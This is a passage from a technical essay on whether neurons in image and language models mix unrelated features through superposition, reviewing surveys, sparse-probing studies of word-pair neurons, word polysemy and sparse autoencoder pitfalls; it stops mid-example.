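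A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is only weak evidence that training avoids pairing features that appear together. Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally common classes, each photograph shows only one class, and every feature belongs to one class. If a neuron receives two features at random, the probability that they belong to different classes is about 0.999. If training avoids every pair that could appear together, the probability is 1. Finding one neuron with features from different classes favors avoidance over chance by a factor of only about 1.001. Finding a thousand such neurons, with no exceptions, would favor it by a factor of about 2.7.

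Broader features would be more informative. If the features belonged to ten groups instead of 1,000 classes, a random pair would come from different groups nine times in ten, so about 22 neurons without a same-group pair would favor avoidance by a factor of ten. This holds only if the neurons are selected without regard to their meanings, but researchers usually present a neuron as polysemantic because its meanings seem unrelated.

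ImageNet's one-object format also limits what superposition predicts about which features will share a neuron. If almost no two classes appear together, almost any pair of features from different classes can share a neuron with little interference, so training has little reason to prefer one such pair over another. Superposition may therefore occur readily in models trained on ImageNet, but a preference for combining features that rarely co-occur would be hard to detect.

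More useful evidence would come from features that appear in the same photographs, such as parts of an animal, or people and the objects they hold. Neuron 55 responds to one such pair, cat faces and cat legs. Under the assumptions above, three features assigned at random would include two from the same class only about 0.3% of the time. Neither chance nor a tendency to put co-occurring features on separate neurons explains this pair well. The face and legs probably belong to one broader cat feature, or the network benefits from representing them together.

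Parts of the same concept may also rarely appear in the same photograph. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a grocery store neuron, which must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront, although a photograph usually shows only one of them. A low co-occurrence ratio would not make this neuron polysemantic, since both views are evidence of a grocery store.

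Counts based on single labels can also miss features that occur together, since a photograph labeled "dog" may show a dog in a car. An accurate count would require images in which every object is marked. Gupta and Kumar describe an older method, Network Dissection, that uses such data. It compares where a neuron is active with outlines of the objects, parts and materials in each image. The same outlines could show whether two features both fall within a neuron's receptive field, and how often equally common features represented by different neurons do so.

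A quicker check is to look at the pictures that activate a neuron most. If the neuron adds the contributions of two features, pictures with both should be among them. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of a million photographs. If the features were independent, about 100 photographs would contain both, enough to fill a list of the top 50. If none of the top 50 contained both, this would suggest that the features occur together less often than chance, unless they usually fall in different regions of the photograph or the network suppresses one of them. If each feature were present in only 0.1% of photographs, the expected number with both would be one, so the list would provide almost no evidence.

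### Early surveys of language models

A passage of text often covers several subjects, so surveys of language models avoid some of the problems of using one-object photographs. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an early survey by Geva and colleagues in 2020 found that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. This suggests that neurons with a single meaning are uncommon, but the average does not show whether a neuron's patterns are unrelated or how often they appear together.

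*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which avoided the problem of choosing which ones to study. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from examples of its activity. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the prediction by how well it correlated with the real activations.

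Most scores were low. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 and that most of these were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, gives an average of 0.147 for layer 10. If this score is a correlation, the typical explanation in that layer accounted for about 2% of the variation.

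The remaining 98.3% of neurons are not all polysemantic. OpenAI points out that a neuron may represent one concept that people have no word for, or behave in a way too complex for a short description. GPT-4 may also have missed the right explanation, since people wrote better ones. The procedure does not test whether a neuron's meanings are unrelated.

A high score for an explanation doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons GPT-4 had explained were active on all the text that matched its explanations and on no other text. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates.

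*Polysemanticity is a misnomer* reaches a different conclusion from a less formal inspection of the same model, GPT-2 XL. The inspection found hardly any neurons that combined unrelated things. Many seemed to represent an abstract concept that takes different forms, such as the closing remarks of a sales email. This is one person's impression, but it shows how much the count of polysemantic neurons can depend on who describes them.

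### Mixed neurons in a one-layer model

The mixtures are clearer in a small transformer, with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their example of a polysemantic neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages sent to a web server to request a page) and Korean text.

Neuron 489 responds to several languages other than English. The researchers found it by training a sparse autoencoder on the layer and looking for the neuron whose activity correlated most with a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up only a small part of what activated it. The researchers suggest that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they are "essentially mutually exclusive".

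They did not count how often the languages appear together, and that frequency depends on the unit of text. A token in Arabic script cannot also be in Korean script, so the co-occurrence ratio for single tokens is zero by definition. A longer passage, such as a translation or a language lesson, could contain both. The neuron may instead represent a single broader feature, "text that is not in English".

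Neuron 470 fits the prediction less well. It correlates more than any other neuron with a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but it also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. These differ as tokens but often appear in the same technical documents, so whether the neuron counts for or against the prediction again depends on the size of the text window.

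Bricken, Templeton and colleagues also compared neurons with latents without hand-picking examples. One researcher scored samples from 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. The samples covered the full range of activations, because strong activations alone can make a neuron look more coherent than it is. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Where the rater had no hypothesis about a neuron, there is no list of its features, so the scores cannot be used to check whether those features appear together.

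*Towards Monosemanticity* also describes how neurons can mix mutually exclusive features without superposition. Suppose exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is always present, each determines a different next token, and the model has one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts correctly when A is present and must otherwise guess among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

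Training favors the polysemantic neuron. This is not superposition, because no later layer can recover which of the neuron's features was present. The researchers report that neurons remained polysemantic even in models trained with only one neuron active at a time. In such models, features on the same neuron could be mutually exclusive although the network does not store them in a recoverable form.

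### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods allow for more than one description per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a neuron several descriptions and uses a separate score to assess how well they capture distinct concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the task of explaining a neuron among several language-model agents, because a single explanation often misses some of the neuron's meanings. These methods could supply the lists of features that a co-occurrence test needs, but the descriptions alone do not show how often the concepts appear in the same input.

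Other recent surveys take their concepts from labeled datasets. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. For each class in a dataset, they selected the 30% of neurons with the highest activations, and called a neuron polysemantic if it was selected for more than one class. On IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the GPT-2 neurons selected for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%.

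Two random lists of this size would overlap by 30%, so the observed overlap is about twice the amount expected by chance. But a neuron with high activations on all text would appear in both lists, as would a neuron that responds to discussion of films, and neither would have to represent praise and criticism as separate features. In addition, the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the hidden states that pass between layers. These states have no privileged basis, so mixed meanings are less surprising.

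Haider and colleagues also found that different classes tended to produce different ranges of activation on the same neuron. These ranges could help a later layer identify which class is present, but less reliably when a text has features of both classes, because the combined activation could fall in the wrong range.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They measured what fraction of the neurons most active for a concept also responded to other concepts. Some of their datasets label whole texts by subject, and others label single words, for example by part of speech. Nouns and verbs appear together in almost every sentence, but a given word is normally labeled as only one of them. Whether two concepts count as co-occurring can therefore depend on whether co-occurrence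 is measured per sentence or per word.

Datasets with one label per text have the same weakness as ImageNet. Every review in IMDB is labeled either positive or negative, so the two classes never appear together, although many reviews contain both praise and criticism. Haider and colleagues' examples from AG News, a collection of news articles with one subject label each, include an article about Wi-Fi subscription plans that produced high activations on one Llama neuron. The article concerns both technology and business, but a count based on the labels would record only one of these subjects.

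## Sparse probing of language models

In sparse probing, researchers start with a feature and look for the few neurons that best predict it, rather than starting with a neuron and looking for what it responds to, as in the surveys. They define the feature before they look at any neuron, so they can't tailor the definition to what a neuron does. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues used this method to look for superposition and found what they believe is the first example of it in the neurons of a real language model.

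### How a sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the input has some feature. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. It multiplies each of their activations by a weight, adds the results, and predicts that the feature is present if the total is above a threshold. With k = 1, the probe uses the neuron that best detects the feature. If that neuron detects the feature poorly but three neurons together detect it well, the network may represent the feature with a combination of neurons.

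Choosing the neurons is the hard part of sparse probing because there are so many possible sets. Each layer of Pythia 1B, one of the models in the study, has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to search for the best set. The simplest method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the feature. The most thorough can prove that it has found the best set, but it often hit a one-minute time limit.

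They scored probes on new data with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The simple and the thorough method did about equally well. With one neuron, both had an average F1 of 0.83. With eight, the simple method reached 0.89 and the thorough one 0.90. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.57 with one neuron and 0.76 with eight, so even these carried some information about most features.

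The study covered seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The more than 100 features fall into ten categories:

- the language of a passage
- the programming language of a file
- the source of a document
- parts of speech
- grammatical relations between words
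- word forms, such as verb tense
- visible properties of the text, such as capital letters
- compound words
- elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language
- facts about people, such as their occupation

Some properties had no sparse representation. A probe for false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect it detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

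### Neurons that detect word pairs

A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the detokenization hypothesis, which holds that early layers join such tokens into words and phrases. Text contains so many useful phrases that a layer could hardly have a separate neuron for each.

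Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 word pairs, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". They began with the 1,000 most common pairs in their data and discarded those in which one word made the other too predictable. From the rest, they picked pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each pair, they used 2,000 short passages that ended with that pair and 8,000 that ended with a different pair containing only one of its words.

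For every pair, many single neurons distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens). For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model (70M.L1.N111) responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

However, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of training text came from the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at these examples might conclude that the neuron detects a German word.

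The probe's high score is misleading because the phrase is far more common in the probe's data than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of a phrase and on 1% of all other inputs. If the phrase makes up 20% of the examples, as it did here, precision is 0.96 and F1 is 0.98. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, it accounts for only about one in a thousand of the neuron's activations.

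The same problem affected other features. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings.

### Three neurons that isolate one phrase

No single neuron was specific to "social security", but Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire for the phrase and mostly don't fire for pairs containing only one of its words. Each also responds to other text, sometimes more strongly, but other text rarely activates all three. The sum of their activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

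A simplified coding scheme shows how much a layer could gain from this. Suppose each phrase activates three neurons at strength 1, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. The activations of a phrase's three neurons add up to 3 when that phrase is present and to at most 1 when a different phrase is present instead. A layer of 8,192 neurons could represent about 11 million such phrases, with each neuron responding to about 4,000 of them.

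Like the codes in the toy models, this one fails when several features appear together. N-grams of a fixed length avoid this problem because exactly one of them ends at any given token. For example, "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token, so they can cause alternating interference but not simultaneous interference.

Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason why n-grams suit superposition. A neuron can detect "social security" from two clear signals, the current token and the one before it, so its activations with and without the phrase are far apart. Recognizing French may require combining many weak clues, so the network may represent "is French" more like a probability than a yes-or-no property. Interference is then harder to filter out, because a small false signal looks like weak evidence.

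The researchers also tested whether individual neurons mattered by comparing the 50 best single neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons predicted the word pairs better. This counts against the idea that the features lie in arbitrary directions, since neurons would then have no advantage over other directions.

Larger models did not need noticeably fewer neurons to detect the word pairs, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. If a shortage of neurons were the only reason neurons mix features, one might expect a model with 43 times as many neurons to represent common phrases more simply. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn these phrases, and that larger models use their extra neurons for rarer features or finer versions of existing ones. If so, a larger model can be as short of neurons as a small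 one.

### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues looked for further evidence in the models' weights. They started with a way to store n mutually exclusive features in two dimensions and recover them exactly. The feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius α. When one feature is present at strength 1, its own readout is α² and that of its nearest neighbors is α² cos(2π/n). A bias b must bring the neighbors down to zero and leave the correct readout at 1, so

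α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

b = −α² cos(2π/n) = 1 − α²

Five features need directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45. Ten need a length of 2.3 and a bias of −4.2, and a hundred need a length of 22.5 and a bias of about −506. As more features share the plane, neighboring directions become more alike, so the network must magnify the small differences between them and subtract almost everything they have in common.

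The researchers therefore multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. In all seven models, the early layers differed from the later ones as this construction predicts. The researchers concluded that the first quarter of the layers containing neurons uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is an imperfect guide to polysemantic neurons. It has one output neuron for each feature, so the neurons with large weights and negative biases are all *monosemantic*, and only their input is in superposition. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues had the same pattern, and their most polysemantic neurons had positive biases.

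Some seemingly monosemantic neurons in trained language models show the same signs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. These neurons usually have a clear interpretation, but they typically have larger weights and more negative biases than others in the same layer. The weights alone therefore can't identify a polysemantic neuron, though this doesn't contradict the difference between early and late layers.

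Early layers may also need negative biases simply because they join tokens. A neuron that detects only "social security" could compute ReLU(x + y − 1), where x indicates the first word and y the second. Without the −1, it would fire for either word alone. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that twelve language models join tokens into words mainly in the first 6% to 30% of their layers, roughly where Gurnee and colleagues found the unusual weights.

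### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected to find monosemantic neurons for features that describe a whole passage, such as its language. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes on the averages. They then checked the selected neurons token by token and found some that fire almost only in French, in code in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. One neuron in the 1B model responds to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word.

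To see whether the models use these neurons, the researchers fixed one neuron at zero and measured the change in the model's prediction error, or loss. Removing the French neuron raised loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Loss on text in other contexts barely changed. Shi and colleagues note that the small effect in the larger model limits what one can conclude about the neuron's importance. Other neurons may carry much of the same information.

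Gurnee and colleagues offer two reasons why such features might have their own neurons. The features are important enough to justify using a whole neuron, and they are harder to superpose because they are not necessarily binary or mutually exclusive. For example, a passage can be both French and legal, and each of its tokens also completes some n-gram. If one neuron represented both French and a common French phrase, the two features would often be active at once.

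The second reason is less convincing for French and Go code, which seldom appear together and could share a neuron with little interference. Importance is a better explanation for them, since important features also tended to get their own neurons in the toy models. One neuron in the much smaller transformer of *Towards Monosemanticity* did respond to several languages.

The French neuron may also be less specific than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues note that even important features could share neurons with rare, anti-correlated features. Superposition favors such pairings, and the rare features are especially hard to find. Suppose the French neuron also helped with an English phrase that appears once in 100,000 tokens. Even if removing the neuron raised the loss on that phrase by 5, the average loss on English text would rise by only 0.00005. Finding such a feature requires searching for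 the neuron's strongest activations in text without French.

### Superposition or composition

A probe that needs several neurons is not necessarily evidence of superposition, because the feature may be composed of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "is an athlete". They found separate neurons for different sports, and a probe could detect athletes by adding up their activations. The neurons would then be monosemantic even though no single one detected every athlete.

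One can identify a union of this kind by checking when each neuron fires. In a union, each athlete would activate only the neuron for one sport, whereas in superposition all the neurons in the code respond to the same feature. The three "social security" neurons all fire for the same phrase, so they are not a union.

This check does not work for a conjunction, in which several features must be present at once. A network could recognize a living female soccer player with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would fire for such a player, and a probe would need all three to classify accurately. The "social security" neurons can't simply represent the words "social" and "security" separately, because they mostly don't fire for word pairs that contain only one of them. But they could represent less obvious properties that the phrase shares with other text,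 as Shi and colleagues also observe.

The other text that activates each neuron could help distinguish the two explanations. If the neurons form a conjunction, the examples that activate each one should share a property, such as being about soccer. Nothing obvious connects "prime factors", "International Coven" and German words beginning with "Schönhe", which makes composition an unlikely explanation for neurons like 70M.L1.N111, although these examples may share a property nobody has thought of.

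Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They tested 21 word pairs, while a layer of even the smallest model has 2,048 neurons. Beyond that, they relied on their estimate of how much a language model must distinguish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Phrases that could never occur together

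At a single token, any two different two-token phrases have a co-occurrence ratio of 0, whether or not they share a neuron. Neurons that respond to several such phrases are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear for the prediction that features sharing a neuron rarely co-occur.

The study shows that early neurons mix features heavily in a case where simultaneous interference is impossible. The theory predicts this, and finding early neurons devoted to single phrases would have been evidence against it. The study doesn't show that training selectively puts features that rarely occur together on the same neuron, because it didn't compare phrases on the same neuron with phrases on different neurons, and at a single token this comparison would have found no difference.

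Incidental polysemanticity is also consistent with this observation. Lecomte and colleagues assume that each input contains only one feature, which is unrealistic for most features but accurate for n-grams of a fixed length. If two such phrases happened to share a neuron at the start of training, they would never occur together, so no joint occurrence would cause training to separate them. However, the large number of phrases favors superposition, because the incidental account concerns layers with enough neurons for every feature.

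Counting phrases over whole documents would produce nonzero ratios, but these would matter only if the network used the document's subject to determine which phrase had activated the neuron.

A more informative test would pair phrases with features that can be present at the same token, such as the subject of the passage. "Social security" must be much more common than chance in text about the US government and almost absent from Go code. If training avoids interference, neurons that respond to the phrase should also respond to Go code more often than to text about government, after allowing for how many neurons respond to each. If interference plays no part, neurons that respond to the phrase should be no more likely than other neurons to respond to either subject. Constructive interference would produce the opposite pattern to avoiding interference, with more of the phrase's neurons responding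 to text about government than to Go code, after the same adjustment.

### Probing newer models

Pythia dates from 2023, and most recent open models have a different type of neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each neuron in these models passes one weighted sum through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. This product can be strongly negative as well as positive, so the paper treats the two signs of each neuron as separate features. One neuron can therefore hold an antipodal pair, which is impossible with a ReLU. Nobody appears to have tested whether the features on opposite signs of these neurons rarely occur together, although the theory is clearest for this case.

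Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce a layer's computation with a larger number of sparsely active features. They used 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With k = 1, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features in all eight models, with average scores between 0.81 and 0.86.

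Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test of Gurnee and colleagues from 21 word pairs to 1,500, choosing pairs with especially high co-occurrence ratios. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average score of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer. With eight neurons, the average rose to between 0.98 and 0.99. This agrees with the earlier finding that a few neurons together identify a phrase much better than one does.

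They then looked at the text that most strongly activated the best neuron for each pair. This text contained the pair in none of the 1,500 cases in Gemma 3 4B and in 0.6% of cases in Qwen 3 4B. The pattern Gurnee and colleagues saw in 70M.L1.N111 therefore seems to be typical. If each neuron's phrases were equally likely to produce its strongest activation, zero cases in 1,500 would imply that these neurons respond to at least about 500 phrases each.

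Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude more cautiously that a probe can score well even if the neuron doesn't represent the phrase. The neuron may respond to something else that distinguishes the examples, such as the subject of the passage or a word's form regardless of its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the second problem for ambiguous words such as "bank". The same caution applies to the original study, although its wider search found that 70M.L1.N111 does fire for several specific phrases.

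Transcoder features matched the word pairs much more often, in 75.6% of cases for Gemma 3 4B. That doesn't prove that the model itself has a feature for each pair. For Qwen 3 4B, two transcoders with similar probe scores had match rates of 21.7% and 2.6%, and they differed mainly in their training.

The match rate was also higher in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides most of its neurons into groups and runs only a few groups on each token. Among these neurons, the strongest activation contained the word pair in 20.1% of cases. According to Shi and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted less superposition in such models, since extra neurons add little computation if they rarely run. Each layer has 90,112 of these neurons, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The result fits the idea that a shortage of neurons causes mixing, but the two models differ in many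 other ways.

Some neurons in current models are more specific than the word-pair results suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker activations are more mixed. They also found a case similar to "social security", but in a later layer. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it has no neuron dedicated to the color and instead activates three polysemantic ones.

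Newer work also gives reasons to compare any sparse probe with a random baseline. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) trained probes to detect factual errors in a model's output. Selected neurons beat random ones when the probe could use only a few neurons, but a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the same information. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result that suitable networks with random weights allow a linear readout of every combination of two input features. "Social" followed by "security" is such a combination, so a probe might find it even in an untrained network. But that readout can use the whole layer, so the result is a weaker explanation for a code that needs only three neurons.

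Probes are least reliable for features that often occur together, which are the features that matter most to the prediction. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and varied how strongly pairs of these properties were correlated. Linear probes for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B identified the properties consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5 and less well above it. If two features nearly always appear together, a probe for one may select a neuron that represents only the other, and the neuron will then seem to represent both. To avoid this, a study of co-occurrence would need to train its probes on data in which the features vary independently, and then count how often the features appear together in ordinary text.

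## Whether the features counted on a neuron are separate and unrelated

A co-occurrence ratio describes a pair of features, so even when every count is correct, a mistake in the list of features can produce low ratios that could be mistaken for evidence of superposition. Someone who lists one feature as two, under names that never apply at the same time, will find a ratio of zero for that pair. Leaving out the pairs that appear together most often makes the remaining ratios look low.

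### One word with two meanings

The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A neuron that fires for both meanings looks polysemantic, but it may just detect the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa tried to measure how much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from words with more than one meaning.

They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had labeled the senses of many of the words. They then compared neuron activations at the chosen word in four kinds of sentence pairs:

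| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. (Cosine similarity is 1 for activations in identical proportions and 0 for activations at right angles.)

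The study divides this difference by the gap between the two extreme cases, which are the same word with the same meaning and different words with different meanings. For LLaMA-2-70B, this ratio is 0.45. If word form adds an amount F to the similarity and meaning adds an amount M, the ratio equals (F − M)/(F + M), so 0.45 means that word form contributes about 72% of the added similarity. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share falls from 87% to about 65%. Later layers evidently separate the meanings better, but word form still contributes more than meaning.

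The study's two figures for how much shared word forms affect measurements of polysemanticity are very different. About 57% of the input pairs that activate a neuron flagged as polysemantic share a word form. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected GPT-2's neuron scores for word form, they reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers.

The figures differ partly because the first counts pairs of inputs and the second counts neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on nine sentences, of which seven contain "bank", one contains "foot" and one contains "dance". Of the 36 possible pairs of sentences, 21 (58%) share the word "bank". But the neuron also responds to two unrelated words, so it would still be polysemantic if we discarded those pairs.

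The two figures also come from different samples. The 57% applies only to sentences about words with several meanings. The data contain about ten sentences for each meaning, so the same word recurs far more often than in ordinary text. The 6.5% to 10.4% is a deliberately low estimate, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that best detect each word, about 1.6% of a GPT-2 layer.

Some of the neurons that the study treats as encoding a word's form may have little to do with the word. The study calls a neuron sense-blind, and treats it as encoding word form, if its average activations for a word's two meanings differ by less than half a standard deviation. A word detector would respond equally to both meanings, but so would a unit that has little to do with the word. The study applies the same test to SAE latents, and one latent in a GPT-2 SAE was sense-blind for 232 words, including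 "foot", "church" and "dance". That latent was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it cannot identify any of those words.

Two meanings of a word seldom appear in the same context, which is a problem for the co-occurrence test. A single use of "bank" normally has only one meaning, so the ratio at a single token is zero, and few passages mention both lenders and riversides. If a researcher lists the two meanings as separate features of a neuron that detects the word, the neuron will seem to combine features that rarely occur together.

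The size of the error depends on how many of the listed pairs are two meanings of one word. If all other pairs had a ratio of 1, the average would fall to 0.9 if a tenth of the pairs were of this kind, and to 0.43 if 57% were. The study didn't measure this share, because it counted pairs of inputs and neurons rather than pairs of features.

Synonyms can cause the opposite error. "Doctor" and "physician" often appear in the same document. If a neuron responds to their shared meaning, counting them as two features would raise the ratio measured over documents.

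Shared words do not explain all polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for "prime factors" that also responds to "International Coven", although the two phrases have no words in common.

### Patterns that look like features

People can also see a feature where the network has none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to represent a single, simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They found the same for linear combinations of activations, which correspond to directions that need not line up with any neuron.

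A set of examples that seem to share a feature is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that feature. These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's embeddings, which have no privileged basis, so the result may not apply to neurons with their own nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with a nonlinearity predicted word pairs better than random directions did.

The choice of text matters too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of the embeddings and partly to typical text collections covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

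Combining examples from different datasets could distort a co-occurrence count. Suppose a neuron's strongest examples are questions about software in one dataset and scenes of farewell in a collection of novels. A researcher who combined the two lists would record two features that almost never occur together, but this would be a result of the choice of datasets. The neuron might respond to something broader that takes a different form in each dataset.

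Automatic descriptions have a similar weakness. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples of its activity, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the latent was active.

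Descriptions of latents from random models often scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. For Pythia-6.9B, scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

That control suggests why the random models did so well. Even with random weights, a network produces related activations each time it receives the same token. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires for one token, and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

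Latents of this kind would also produce the co-occurrence pattern expected of superposition. If one fires only for "river" and another only for "loan", they are never active on the same token, so their ratio is zero. This pattern cannot be a result of training, because the network was never trained.

These results don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they do. Tests with known answers can distinguish SAEs for trained models from SAEs for random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which the best SAE for a model trained on chess moves scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while SAEs for a model of the same design with random weights scored 0.01. Random weights in the SAE itself are harder to detect. In another study they describe, SAEs whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on automated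 descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

SAEs could still supply the long lists of features that a co-occurrence test needs. Researchers would train an SAE on the activations of a layer of neurons. Each latent's direction has a weight on every neuron, so two latents share a neuron if both have a large weight on it. Researchers would then run the model on ordinary text, record which latents are active at each token, and compute the co-occurrence ratio of every pair. An SAE trained on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, would not work because the residual stream's coordinates are not neurons.

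The method assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature. But Mencattini and colleagues showed that an SAE with a limited number of latents can reduce its error by merging features that are often active together. In their theory, features have directions at right angles to each other and are either absent or present at strength 1. The squared error on an input is the number of features the SAE misses plus the number it wrongly adds.

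When the SAE merges two features that often occur together, the pair drops off the list and the average measured ratio falls. Suppose 100 pairs of features share a neuron, 10 of them with a ratio of 10 and 90 with a ratio of 0. The true average is 1. If the SAE merges five of the high-ratio pairs, the average of the remaining 95 is 0.53, and if it merges all ten, the average is 0. A shortage of high ratios would be the clearest sign of superposition, but merging can create that shortage even if the network does put features that often occur together on the same neuron.

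A comparison with pairs on different neurons would correct for this only if the SAE merged pairs equally often in both groups, which it probably does not. Suppose a latent represents two features of length 1 with a direction halfway between theirs, and c is the dot product of the two features' directions. When only one feature is present, the smallest possible squared error is (1 − c)/2, which is 0.5 if the features are at right angles and 0.25 if c is 0.5. Features that raise the activation of the same neuron will often have a positive dot product, so merging them adds less error. The SAE would then remove more high ratios from the pairs that share a neuron, producing the same pattern that superposition predicts for the network itself. This argument goes beyond the theory of Mencattini and colleagues, which covers only features at right angles.

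An SAE can also turn two features that often meet into two latents that never do. Suppose the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, and the inputs are as follows:

- B alone on 5% of inputs
- A and B together on 5%
- C alone on 2%
- A alone on 1%
- none of the three on the rest

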